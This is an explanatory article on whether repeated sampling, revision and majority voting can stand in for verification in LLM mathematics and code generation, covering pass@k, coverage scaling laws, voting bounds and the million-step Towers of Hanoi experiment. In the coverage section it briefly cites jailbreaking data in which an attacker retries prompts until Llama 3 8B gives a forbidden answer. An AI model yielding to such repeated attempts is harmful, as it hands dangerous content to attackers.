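# Whether Repeated Sampling and Iteration Can Replace Verification in LLM Reasoning and Code Generation

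## Attempts, revisions and checks: what is being compared

A large language model generates text one small piece (a token) at a time. Given the same mathematics problem or programming task twice, it often produces different answers, and one may be right and the other wrong. Developers use this variation by asking the same question many times and keeping one of the answers, or by showing the model an earlier answer and asking for a better one. Both practices are called test-time computation, or inference scaling, because they use computing power to run an existing model instead of training or renting a stronger one.

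Neither repeated sampling nor iteration establishes by itself that an answer is correct. That is the purpose of verification, which can mean running a program against tests, having software check a proof, or asking an expert. Verification can be expensive and is sometimes impossible, while generating another answer is cheap. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the average price of a single answer to a hard mathematics or programming problem ranged from one to eighteen US cents across five low-cost models. Repetition is therefore an attractive substitute for verification, but whether it can work depends a good deal on what it is supposed to accomplish.

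### Why the same prompt gives different answers

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At a low temperature, the software nearly always draws the most likely token. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens are drawn more often. An early difference can affect the rest of the answer. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Pass@k* that two runs of the same programming prompt may differ only in a variable name or may use entirely different algorithms.

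Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, a model's answer to the same prompt can change because of rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch changes with the load and affects the order of additions. Users can't control this. For two older small models, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that the share of distinct outputs at temperature 0 was about 24% for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new text.

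### Attempts and revisions

An attempt is an answer that the model produces without seeing any earlier answer, while a revision is one that it produces after seeing an earlier answer, usually by editing it. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference formally. In parallel sampling, every answer comes from the same distribution, which depends only on the prompt. In sequential sampling, the distribution for the *n*th answer depends on the prompt and on either all the earlier answers or only the latest one.

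Independence between attempts guarantees only that a mistake in one attempt does not affect the next. If a model misreads a certain problem 80% of the time, every independent attempt at that problem still has an 80% chance of misreading it.

Gu and colleagues found that, for the same number of answers, independent attempts with a selection step did better than revision on competition mathematics and programming problems, even though a model that sees its earlier answer can ignore it and start again. They tested three explanations. Giving the revision chains the same selection step narrowed the gap in programming but did not close it. Padding the prompt with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did not visibly hurt performance. That leaves their third explanation, that models explore less once they have an answer to look at. In one chain, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth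 answers, with nearly the same wording, to a problem whose answer is 735. The models in this study date from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

In an experiment reported in *ReAPO* (2026), a small model worked on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and either made fresh attempts or retried after being told that its first answer was wrong. Fresh attempts did slightly better when the model could generate only a few answers, but second tries did better when it could generate many, matching the success rate of 2,048 fresh attempts with about 1.7 times fewer answers. Because a checker had told the model that its first try was wrong, the experiment tested repetition and checking together, and it can't show that repetition makes checking unnecessary.

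Coding agents combine attempts and revisions. An agent runs a model in a loop. The model reads files, edits code, runs commands and looks at the results, repeating these steps until it marks the task as finished or its budget runs out. One run counts as a single attempt, but it may contain dozens of revisions.

### What can do the checking

A checker, also called a verifier, is anything that accepts or rejects an answer. For programs, the usual checker is a suite of unit tests, which run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. A suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought of, so wrong code can pass. In the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, for example, each task has a few public tests, which a model may use while it works, and many private ones, which count towards the grade, so a program can pass all the public tests and still fail.

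A proof checker gives much firmer assurance. Lean, the best-known example, is a language for writing mathematics so that software can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to make sure that statement is the one they meant. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses the term "oracle" for a checker that never accepts a wrong answer. It classes proof checkers as oracles, and unit tests and model judges as imperfect.

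A model judge is a language model that receives the question and a proposed answer and returns a verdict. It may be the same model that wrote the answer. A judge can assess almost anything expressed in words, including essays and travel plans for which nobody could write a test. But its verdict is also model output, so it is liable to the same sort of error as the answer.

A benchmark's answer key can also look like a checker. Researchers need it for grading, but a program could also use it to decide when to stop, by sampling until an answer matches the key. This is impossible outside a benchmark, since a user who already had the answer would have no reason to ask. Yang and colleagues therefore use hidden answers and tests only for scoring, and they treat the share of problems with at least one correct candidate as a ceiling that a real system might approach. Any published gain from repetition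 can be judged by the same standard, which is whether the procedure used only information that a user would have.

Checkers also differ in their output. Stroebl and colleagues separate verification, which accepts or rejects each answer on its own, from ranking, which orders several answers from best to worst. Ranking always produces a winner, even when every candidate is wrong, whereas verification can reject them all. A system can therefore use verification, but not ranking, to decide whether to keep trying or stop.

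The same tests can either rank solutions or decide which to accept. Gu and colleagues had a model write extra tests for each programming problem, ranked the solutions by how many tests they passed, and submitted the top one. If they had rejected every solution that failed any test, they would have been using the tests as a checker.

Selection is the broader term and covers any way of choosing which answer to submit. A system can submit the top-ranked answer, the first one a checker accepts, or the one that wins a majority vote. Majority voting needs no checker because it only compares the answers with one another.

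### The parallel with randomised algorithms

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem in randomized algorithms long before language models. A Monte Carlo algorithm may return a wrong answer, while a Las Vegas algorithm never does, but its running time varies from run to run. In an exercise from Motwani and Raghavan's textbook on the subject, which appears in UC Davis' *Randomness and geometry in the design of algorithms*, students turn a Monte Carlo algorithm into a Las Vegas algorithm by adding a check on its answers.

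Suppose each run of the algorithm takes time *T* on average and gives a correct answer with probability *p*, and checking an answer takes time *t*. If we run the algorithm and check its output repeatedly until a check succeeds, the average number of rounds is 1/*p*, so the expected total time is at most (*T* + *t*)/*p*. The probability that *k* rounds all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, for any *p* above zero.

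Repetition can make success likely even when *p* is tiny. Goldberg, in *Introduction to Randomisation*, describes a yes-or-no problem where the algorithm never says "yes" wrongly but finds a true "yes" only once in a million runs. A million runs reduce the chance of missing it to about 37%, and 4.6 million reduce it to 1%. Tell (2024), in *On defining PPT-search problems and PPT-optimization problems*, proves a similar result for problems where the answer is an object to be found, such as a set of numbers with some property. When a fast procedure can recognise good solutions, repetition can raise even a small chance of finding one to near certainty.

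Without a check, the remaining option is to run the algorithm many times and take the majority answer. For a yes-or-no problem, lecture notes from Boston University give the standard guarantee. If each run is right with probability at least 1/2 + ε, the majority of *k* independent runs is wrong with probability at most 2exp(−2ε²*k*). If an algorithm is right 60% of the time, 265 runs are enough to bring the majority's error rate below 1%.

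By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when a single attempt is right less than half the time. With three votes, 60% accuracy rises to 64.8%, but 40% accuracy falls to 35.2% and approaches zero as more votes are added.

When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is the most common. If a model gives the right number 30% of the time and no wrong number more than 10% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always select the right number, but it will almost always select a wrong number that comes up 35% of the time.

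Voting also assumes that correct outputs are identical. *On the possibilities and limitations of pseudodeterministic algorithms* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, 2012) studies algorithms that return the same "canonical" solution with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Repeating such an algorithm and taking the majority output makes the canonical solution more likely. The paper also shows that some problems have no such algorithm. In one example, the task is to produce a string of bits with almost no pattern in it. A random string qualifies at least 99% of the time, but two runs will practically never produce the same string, so a vote cannot find a majority. Computer programs are a milder case, since two correct solutions to the same task seldom match line by line.

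The parallel is weaker when the algorithm is a language model. The designer of a randomised algorithm proves a lower bound on *p* that holds for every input, but nobody has such a bound for a language model. On some problems *p* may be effectively zero, and then no number of attempts helps.

The other difficulty is that the checker can be wrong. If a single check is random but right at least two times in three, one can repeat it on the same answer and take the majority verdict. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) proves that the error then falls exponentially with the number of checks, provided that the checks are independent and that acceptance tracks correctness. Lu warns against confusing this with drawing new answers, which is a form of search and does not make the checker more reliable. The theorem also does not cover judge calls whose errors are correlated,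 as when a judge that misses a bug once will probably miss it again on repeated calls.

### Find, pick out, keep

The phrase "substitute for verification" conflates three things that repetition might do. Repetition might produce a correct answer somewhere among the outputs, pick that answer out from the wrong ones, or keep it until the work ends.

When a system generates several candidates and submits one, its chance of success is the chance that at least one candidate is correct, multiplied by the chance that it chooses a correct one when one exists. Yang and colleagues show how much poor selection can reduce success. They tested five models on 100 programming tasks each, and answering once solved 419 of the 500 cases. Generating three programs and having the same model judge which to submit solved only 376, largely because the judging stage often returned no usable choice. With the same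 candidate programs, submitting the first available one in those cases raised the total to 437, and choosing by the example tests in the problem statement, without a judge, raised it to 453.

A fresh independent attempt leaves earlier answers untouched, but a revision overwrites the previous answer, so a correct one can be lost. Gu and colleagues saw solutions that were correct at the start of a chain become incorrect further along. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) base their account of coding agents on this point in *Looping Is Not Reliability*. Each further revision may repair a fault or introduce a new one, so a system can become more likely to have been right at some moment while becoming less likely to be right now. By this account, revising is still worthwhile as long as the expected repairs outweigh the expected damage, but the number of revisions doesn't show which is larger.

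This matters in practice in late 2026 because coding agents now revise their own work for hours with little supervision. Jiang and colleagues observe that an engineer who deploys an agent runs it once and needs it to work, rather than running it fifty times and picking the best result. Some of an agent's actions are also hard to undo. Yang and colleagues included tasks in which the agent operates apps or a command line, where its actions change the environment and a later attempt can't simply start from a clean state. On such tasks, a system that finds the right answer and then loses it may have no earlier version to return to.

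## Coverage: what many attempts find

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Researchers usually report it as pass@*k*, so pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy and pass@100 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a hundred tries. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For that problem, then,

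pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

and a benchmark's pass@*k* is the average over its problems.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* = 0.02 on each attempt, a hundred attempts contain at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. But on average only two of the hundred are correct, so an answer picked from them at random is right 2% of the time, the same as a single attempt. A user with a reliable checker can find a correct answer 87% of the time, but without one they need a way of choosing that beats chance.

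High coverage shows that the model can produce the correct answer, not that a user would receive it. Even measuring coverage requires checking all hundred attempts, for example against a benchmark's answer key.

### Estimating pass@k

Running exactly *k* attempts per problem and noting whether any succeeded gives a noisy estimate. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. It starts with a larger number of attempts, *n*, of which *c* turn out to be correct, and estimates

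pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers among 100 attempts, the estimate of pass@10 is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 19.1%.

Putting the observed success rate, *c*/*n*, into the first formula is simpler, but Chen and colleagues show that it gives an estimate that is too low on average. In this example, the estimate is 18.3%. The bias arises because (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the probability of failure, rises faster as *p* falls. An observed rate that is too low by chance therefore raises the estimated probability of failure by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it.

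### Ten thousand attempts per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) is the best-known study of coverage. Its title refers to the theorem that a monkey typing at random forever will eventually type any given text. Similarly, any model that gives every text a non-zero probability reaches perfect coverage with unlimited attempts, so the important question is how much coverage it reaches with a realistic number.

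Brown and colleagues used five tasks: grade-school math word problems (GSM8K), harder competition math problems (MATH), formal proofs in Lean (MiniF2F), competitive programming (CodeContests) and real software bug reports (SWE-bench Lite). For the first four, they drew 10,000 independent attempts per problem from two of Meta's Llama 3 models. For SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a full agent run, they ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open coding model, up to 250 times per bug.

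Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Some of the weakest models gained the most. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. On CodeContests, however, no Pythia model solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts.

Repetition could also be cheap. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. This comparison and the 56% figure both depend on having a way to identify the successful attempt, which the benchmark's tests provided in the experiment. Those tests come from the change that fixed the bug, so a developer facing a new bug wouldn't have them yet.

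### Why coverage grows slowly

Brown and colleagues found that coverage, *c*, often follows the curve

*c* ≈ exp(*ak*ᵇ)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and task, both negative. With *a* = −2 and *b* = −0.3, for example, coverage is 14% after one attempt, 37% after ten and 61% after a hundred. Plotted against the logarithm of *k*, the middle of such a curve is almost straight, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar amount. The fit is only approximate, and it was visibly poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean proofs.

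Average coverage grows slowly, even though the formula for a single problem has the chance of total failure shrinking exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential pattern for individual problems on 128 MATH problems. They attribute the slower average to the mix of easy and hard problems in benchmarks. The easy ones are solved within a few attempts, and after that the average depends on problems with ever smaller *p*.

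To illustrate the effect, suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of problems, with *p* = 0.5, 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005. The last column gives the curve with *a* = −2 and *b* = −0.3.

| Attempts | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.005 | *p* = 0.0005 | Whole benchmark | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 36% | 37% |
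| 100 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 5% | 61% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 39% | 85% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99.8% | 88% |

Each group goes from mostly unsolved to almost entirely solved within about two tenfold increases in attempts, but the groups do so one after another, so the score on the whole benchmark rises by roughly 24 points per tenfold increase. The curve follows the law until no hard problems are left. Schaeffer and colleagues found a real case of this in data on jailbreaking, where an attacker keeps trying prompts until a model gives a forbidden answer. Llama 3 8B gave one for every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, and its success curve rose faster than the law predicts.

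After *k* attempts, a problem is likely to remain unsolved only if its *p* is below roughly 1/*k*. If the share of problems with a success probability below *x* is proportional to *x*ᵐ for small *x*, the unsolved share should therefore shrink like *k*⁻ᵐ. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives this by writing the unsolved share as the integral of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over the distribution of *p*. Near zero, the density of that distribution is *Cp*ᵐ⁻¹ for some constant *C*, and substituting *z* = *pk* turns the integral into *C*Γ(*m*)*k*⁻ᵐ for large *k*, where Γ is the gamma function. When coverage is close to 1, the unsolved share nearly equals −log *c*, so this result matches the fitted law with *b* = −*m*. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a benchmark shows this law only if its hard problems have such a distribution.

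Raising coverage therefore takes many more attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, under a power law, halving the unsolved share always takes 2^(1/*m*) times as many attempts, or about ten times as many when *m* = 0.3. If the model has no chance of solving some of the problems, coverage levels off below 100% however many attempts it makes.

The mixture also means that average accuracy doesn't determine pass@*k*. *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two hypothetical models with 50% accuracy. One has a 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. After ten attempts, the first has 99.9% coverage and the second still has 50%.

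Repeated attempts help real models, but less than they would if every task were equally hard. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering compiled software. If every task had been equally hard, four attempts would have solved 96%, but Sol kept failing many of the same tasks.

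### Where coverage levels off

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is good for testing whether coverage has a limit because its answers, typically large integers or complicated exact expressions, are almost impossible to guess. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 of the problems. Coverage was 29% with one run, 35% with two, 39% with four, 43% with eight, 45% with sixteen and 46% with thirty-two. The gain from each doubling tended to shrink, and Epoch's rough extrapolation put the limit below 50%.

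Epoch AI also picked ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each, but it solved none of them. *p* may still have been above zero. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, *p* is about one in a thousand, and it would take 709 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. But the result makes it unlikely that a few dozen more attempts would have solved many of the unsolved problems.

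Switching models helped less than one might hope. Epoch AI's collected runs of several developers' models solved 165 of the problems (57%) at least once, and at least two of the six groups of runs solved 140 of those. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 problems that no other system did.

Newer models can exceed these ceilings. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, ten runs of GPT-5.4 in early 2026 solved 38% of the problems at least once, and all runs of all models up to then had together solved 42%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Later that year, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which implies that it solved most of the problems those earlier runs had missed.

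The advantage of many short attempts over one long one also shrinks as models improve. In a UK AI Security Institute study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 a fixed token budget, which they either spent on a single run or split across ten. Splitting raised the share of problems solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. The benefit was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although with only twelve problems this could easily be noise.

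Even within a single run in that study, models could submit answers repeatedly, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. When they scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The advantage of splitting the budget, or the lack of one, stayed the same under each scoring rule.

### Lucky guesses

When the answer is short, a model can be right without having solved the problem. Ten random guesses at a question with four options will include the correct one 94% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026), which describes a method for training reasoning models, leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@*k* results for this reason. Numerical answers can also be guessed. Every answer in the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at each problem would include the correct answer for about 64% of the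 problems.

Dragoi and colleagues report an extreme case, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 100% coverage on a set of probability problems with 8,192 attempts. Blind guessing would have done so too, because the answers took only 30 different values. They propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given fraction of its attempts. Across five kinds of mathematics problem, the same model solved 15% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, and 1% in at least four-fifths. Coverage at large *k* hides this difference, because a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts counts almost as much as one that it solves every time.

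Luck became important in a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model whenever a program marks its answer correct. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way did better with one attempt, but the base models they started from did better when both had tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model's coverage with 128 attempts was about nine percentage points higher than its trained version's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting both pass@1 and pass@256, since training can raise one while lowering the other. A user who has no checker and will see only one answer should prefer the trained model, even if its coverage is lower.

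The base models' advantage would mean little if it came from guessing, and Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that much of it did. They counted an attempt as correct only if its answer was right and a second model judged its reasoning sound. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was much less clear on easier benchmarks.

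Manual checks, however, make it implausible that rare successes are mostly guesses on grade-school problems like those in GSM8K. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 such problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They found the same for five out of six rarely solved AIME problems, excluding an ambiguous case. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to grade-school problems, and over 90% were sound. These samples are too small to show how common lucky guesses are on the AIME, and the larger comparison by Wen and colleagues relies on the judgments of a small model that makes mistakes.

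Programming is less exposed to guessing, since a random program almost never passes a full set of tests, although wrong code sometimes does.

### Covered but not delivered

On MATH, Brown and colleagues found that the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tested three ways to choose one answer per problem from the same attempts without the answer key: a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The largest accuracy gain from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

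By 10,000 attempts, the model had produced a correct answer to nearly every problem, but the selection methods still submitted a wrong one more than half the time. The new correct answers were too rare to become the most common answer, and although the reward model could in principle have picked them out, it didn't.

The gap between coverage and majority-vote accuracy depends on the model and the task. Bay and Yearick reanalysed the grade-school results and found that the smaller Llama model reached 100% coverage but only 87% accuracy by majority vote. The larger model reached 97% by majority vote. In a separate set of samples, the very small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct attempted each of 500 MATH problems 256 times. Its coverage was 88%, and its majority-vote accuracy levelled off at 45%.

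All of these models date from 2024, and with a stronger model there can be much less to gain from selection. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so even perfect selection among four attempts could add only about 11 points.

The gap between one attempt and many is still wide on problems that a model can barely solve. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, the mathematician Naskręcki describes eleven independent attempts at a problem in arithmetic geometry whose answer is one large integer, reached through seven steps. Only one attempt was correct. The integer is too large to have been a lucky guess, so the model could evidently solve the problem, but someone who asked once would probably have received a wrong answer.

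## Agreement as a substitute for checking

Majority voting samples a model repeatedly and picks the most common answer, without checking whether it is correct. If the model reaches the same answer on most of its attempts, that is some evidence that the answer is right, and getting this evidence requires only more attempts. On some tasks it is enough, which makes majority voting the strongest argument for sampling without verification.

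Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, have a model write out its reasoning on every attempt, then take a majority vote on the final answers alone. They hypothesized that different sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes scatter over many answers. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, a vote over 40 attempts raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

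Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model had assigned to that attempt. This gave 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong attempts. Asking the model to judge its own answers can do worse than counting. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), small Qwen models picked the best of their own eight attempts. A simple count did better in every setting, by 1.3 to 17.3 percentage points, and because it used the same eight attempts, the difference came entirely from how the answer was selected.

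### The correct answer has to lead

Suppose a model gives the correct answer on 40% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer on 30%. The remaining 30% are wrong answers that almost never repeat. The table shows how often a majority vote is right in this case and in the reverse case, where the correct answer has 30% and that wrong answer has 40%.

| Attempts | Correct 40%, leading error 30% | Correct 30%, leading error 40% |
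|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% |
| 100 | 89% | 11% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Voting converges on the correct answer in the first case but makes the wrong answer practically certain in the second. The percentages in the second column rise before they fall because ten votes are enough to eliminate the rare errors but too few to reliably separate the two leading answers. A small trial could therefore suggest that voting helps on a problem where more votes would almost always give the wrong answer.

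How quickly voting converges depends on the gap Δ between the shares of the two most common answers. After *N* votes the expected lead is Δ*N*, while random fluctuations grow only as √*N*, so the lead becomes dependable once *N* is well above 1/Δ². *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² attempts, compared with 1/Δ for best-of-*n*, which submits the attempt with the highest score. A perfect checker's success doesn't depend on the gap, and even in the reverse case above it would find a correct answer among ten attempts 97% of the time.

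A user can't tell from the votes which case applies, because a split of 40 to 30 looks the same whichever answer is right. Average benchmark accuracy doesn't show it either. If a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on half the problems and a 30% chance on the other half, where one wrong answer is more common than the right one, voting over many samples moves accuracy towards 100% on the first half and zero on the second. The average rises from 45% towards 50%, even though accuracy falls on the second half. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found a similar effect in practice, with majority voting hurting small models on most hard science problems.

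### Voting at every step

Voting on the final result works badly for long calculations, because one wrong step usually makes every later step wrong, and the chance that a whole attempt is right shrinks with each step. The alternative is to vote on each step before going on to the next.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out how many calls to the model this takes. Let *n* be the number of steps, δ the permitted probability that anything goes wrong, and γ the gap between the probability of the correct step and that of its likeliest rival. If the program takes *m* votes at a step, the probability that a particular wrong step gets at least as many votes as the correct one is at most exp(−*m*γ²/2), by Hoeffding's inequality. With *A* possible wrong steps, the vote fails with probability at most *A* times that. The whole chain stays within δ if each step fails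 with probability at most δ/*n*, which requires

*m* ≥ 2 log(*An*/δ) / γ²

votes per step. The whole task takes *n* times as many, or on the order of *n*·log(*n*/δ)/γ² calls when *A* is fixed.

Because of the logarithm, the number of votes needed per step grows slowly with the length of the chain. With one rival, a gap γ of 0.5 and a permitted failure probability of 5%, the formula gives 80 votes per step for a chain of a thousand steps and 135 for a chain of a million. Narrowing the gap has a much larger effect here. If γ falls to 0.1, the thousand-step chain needs 1,981 votes per step.

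Zhao and colleagues also prove that, on some tasks, any method that only samples needs at least (*n*/4γ²)·log(*n*/8δ) calls on average, however it combines the samples. In their construction, every step is a choice between two branches of a tree, and the program can't go back. A wrong turn leads to a part of the tree that looks just like the rest, so no later step reveals the mistake. Mistakes in real tasks are often easier to detect, since a slip in a calculation may lead to an absurd result a few steps later, but noticing the absurdity is already a form of checking.

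With a perfect checker for each step, the program can retry until the checker accepts. If an attempt at a step is wrong with probability ε, this takes *n*/(1 − ε) calls on average, and the same number of checks. In the example with a gap of 0.5, where the correct step comes up 75% of the time, that is 1.33 calls per step, whether the chain has a thousand steps or a million. The logarithmic factor disappears because an accepted step is always correct, so a longer chain doesn't require greater certainty at each step. On these figures, voting is more efficient only if a check uses several dozen times the resources of another attempt.

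The bound on voting depends on the gap at the hardest step, and similar-looking steps can differ a lot. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of sixteen calculations. Each calculation multiplies a number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last sixteen digits. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong on average, but repeated attempts showed that the error rate varied sharply from step to step.

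Voting can work well or badly on chains with the same average error rate of 5% per step. If every step fails 5% of the time, a vote of fifteen samples at each step will almost never go wrong. But if fifteen steps of a sixteen-step chain never fail and the other gives the same wrong result 80% of the time, the vote gets that step right less than 1% of the time, and the chain fails whenever that step does.

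The variation did no visible harm in the experiment. With fifteen votes per step, the model solved all six chains tested and made no wrong decision in 96, while without voting it solved 51 chains out of 100. But 96 decisions are too few to establish reliability, because a true error rate of about 3% per decision could also produce this result. At that rate, nearly 40% of sixteen-step chains would fail.

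### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) provides the most impressive demonstration of voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier work, models that had to write out the whole solution almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

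The system made separate calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model, for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, with instructions to give the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move. It completed the puzzle without error.

The mathematics is that of the gambler's ruin, a classic problem about two players who bet until one is broke. If the correct answer comes up with probability *p* and there is a single rival, the correct answer is the first to lead by *d* votes with probability

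1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ)

With *p* = 0.999, a system without voting has almost no chance of getting a million moves right. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, as in the bound by Zhao and colleagues.

The task suited voting unusually well. The strategy in the prompt reduced each move to a simple rule that required no insight: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The steps were small and nearly uniform, and the error rate stayed about the same however many disks there were. Each step had one right answer, so the program could compare votes by exact matching. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that assigning more moves to each call raises the cost exponentially,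 because entire sequences of moves then have to match.

Errors on different attempts were also nearly unrelated. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model got no step wrong both times. With an error rate of around one in a thousand, it would have gotten roughly ten steps wrong both times if it always failed on the same ones.

One exception was move 10,241, which took eighteen votes, far more than any other. In sample answers, the model misread the list of disks on one peg, taking disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto a peg where disk 2 was on top. The misreading produced two different versions of the resulting position, which split the wrong votes. The correct answer won, and extra samples drawn afterwards increased its lead. If the model had misread that position most of the time and always in the same way, voting would have chosen an illegal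 move and the run would have failed.

The experiment also included some checking. The system discarded answers that ran past 750 tokens, answers in the wrong format, and positions in which any of the 20 disks was missing or appeared twice. Discarding these answers reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. Meyerson and colleagues treat such answers as signs that the model has become confused, but a rule that rejects impossible positions is also a weak checker. Before the full run, they also measured error rates on moves whose correct answers they knew, and considered only models that were right more than half the time. A user with no way to check answers couldn't have confirmed that voting would work.

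It is unclear how many useful tasks can be divided up like this. Meyerson and colleagues tested whether a model could carry out a plan, which they distinguish from coming up with the ideas for one. In a preliminary experiment, the model also had to decide how to split up the work, with votes on both the splits and the answers. It solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. These results are encouraging, but multiplication has one right answer and well-known ways of breaking it into parts.

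### Wrong in the same way

Independent attempts by the same model still share its misconceptions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement between answers indicates that they are correct. Fifty-three people on a graduate course sampled 50 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from the AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

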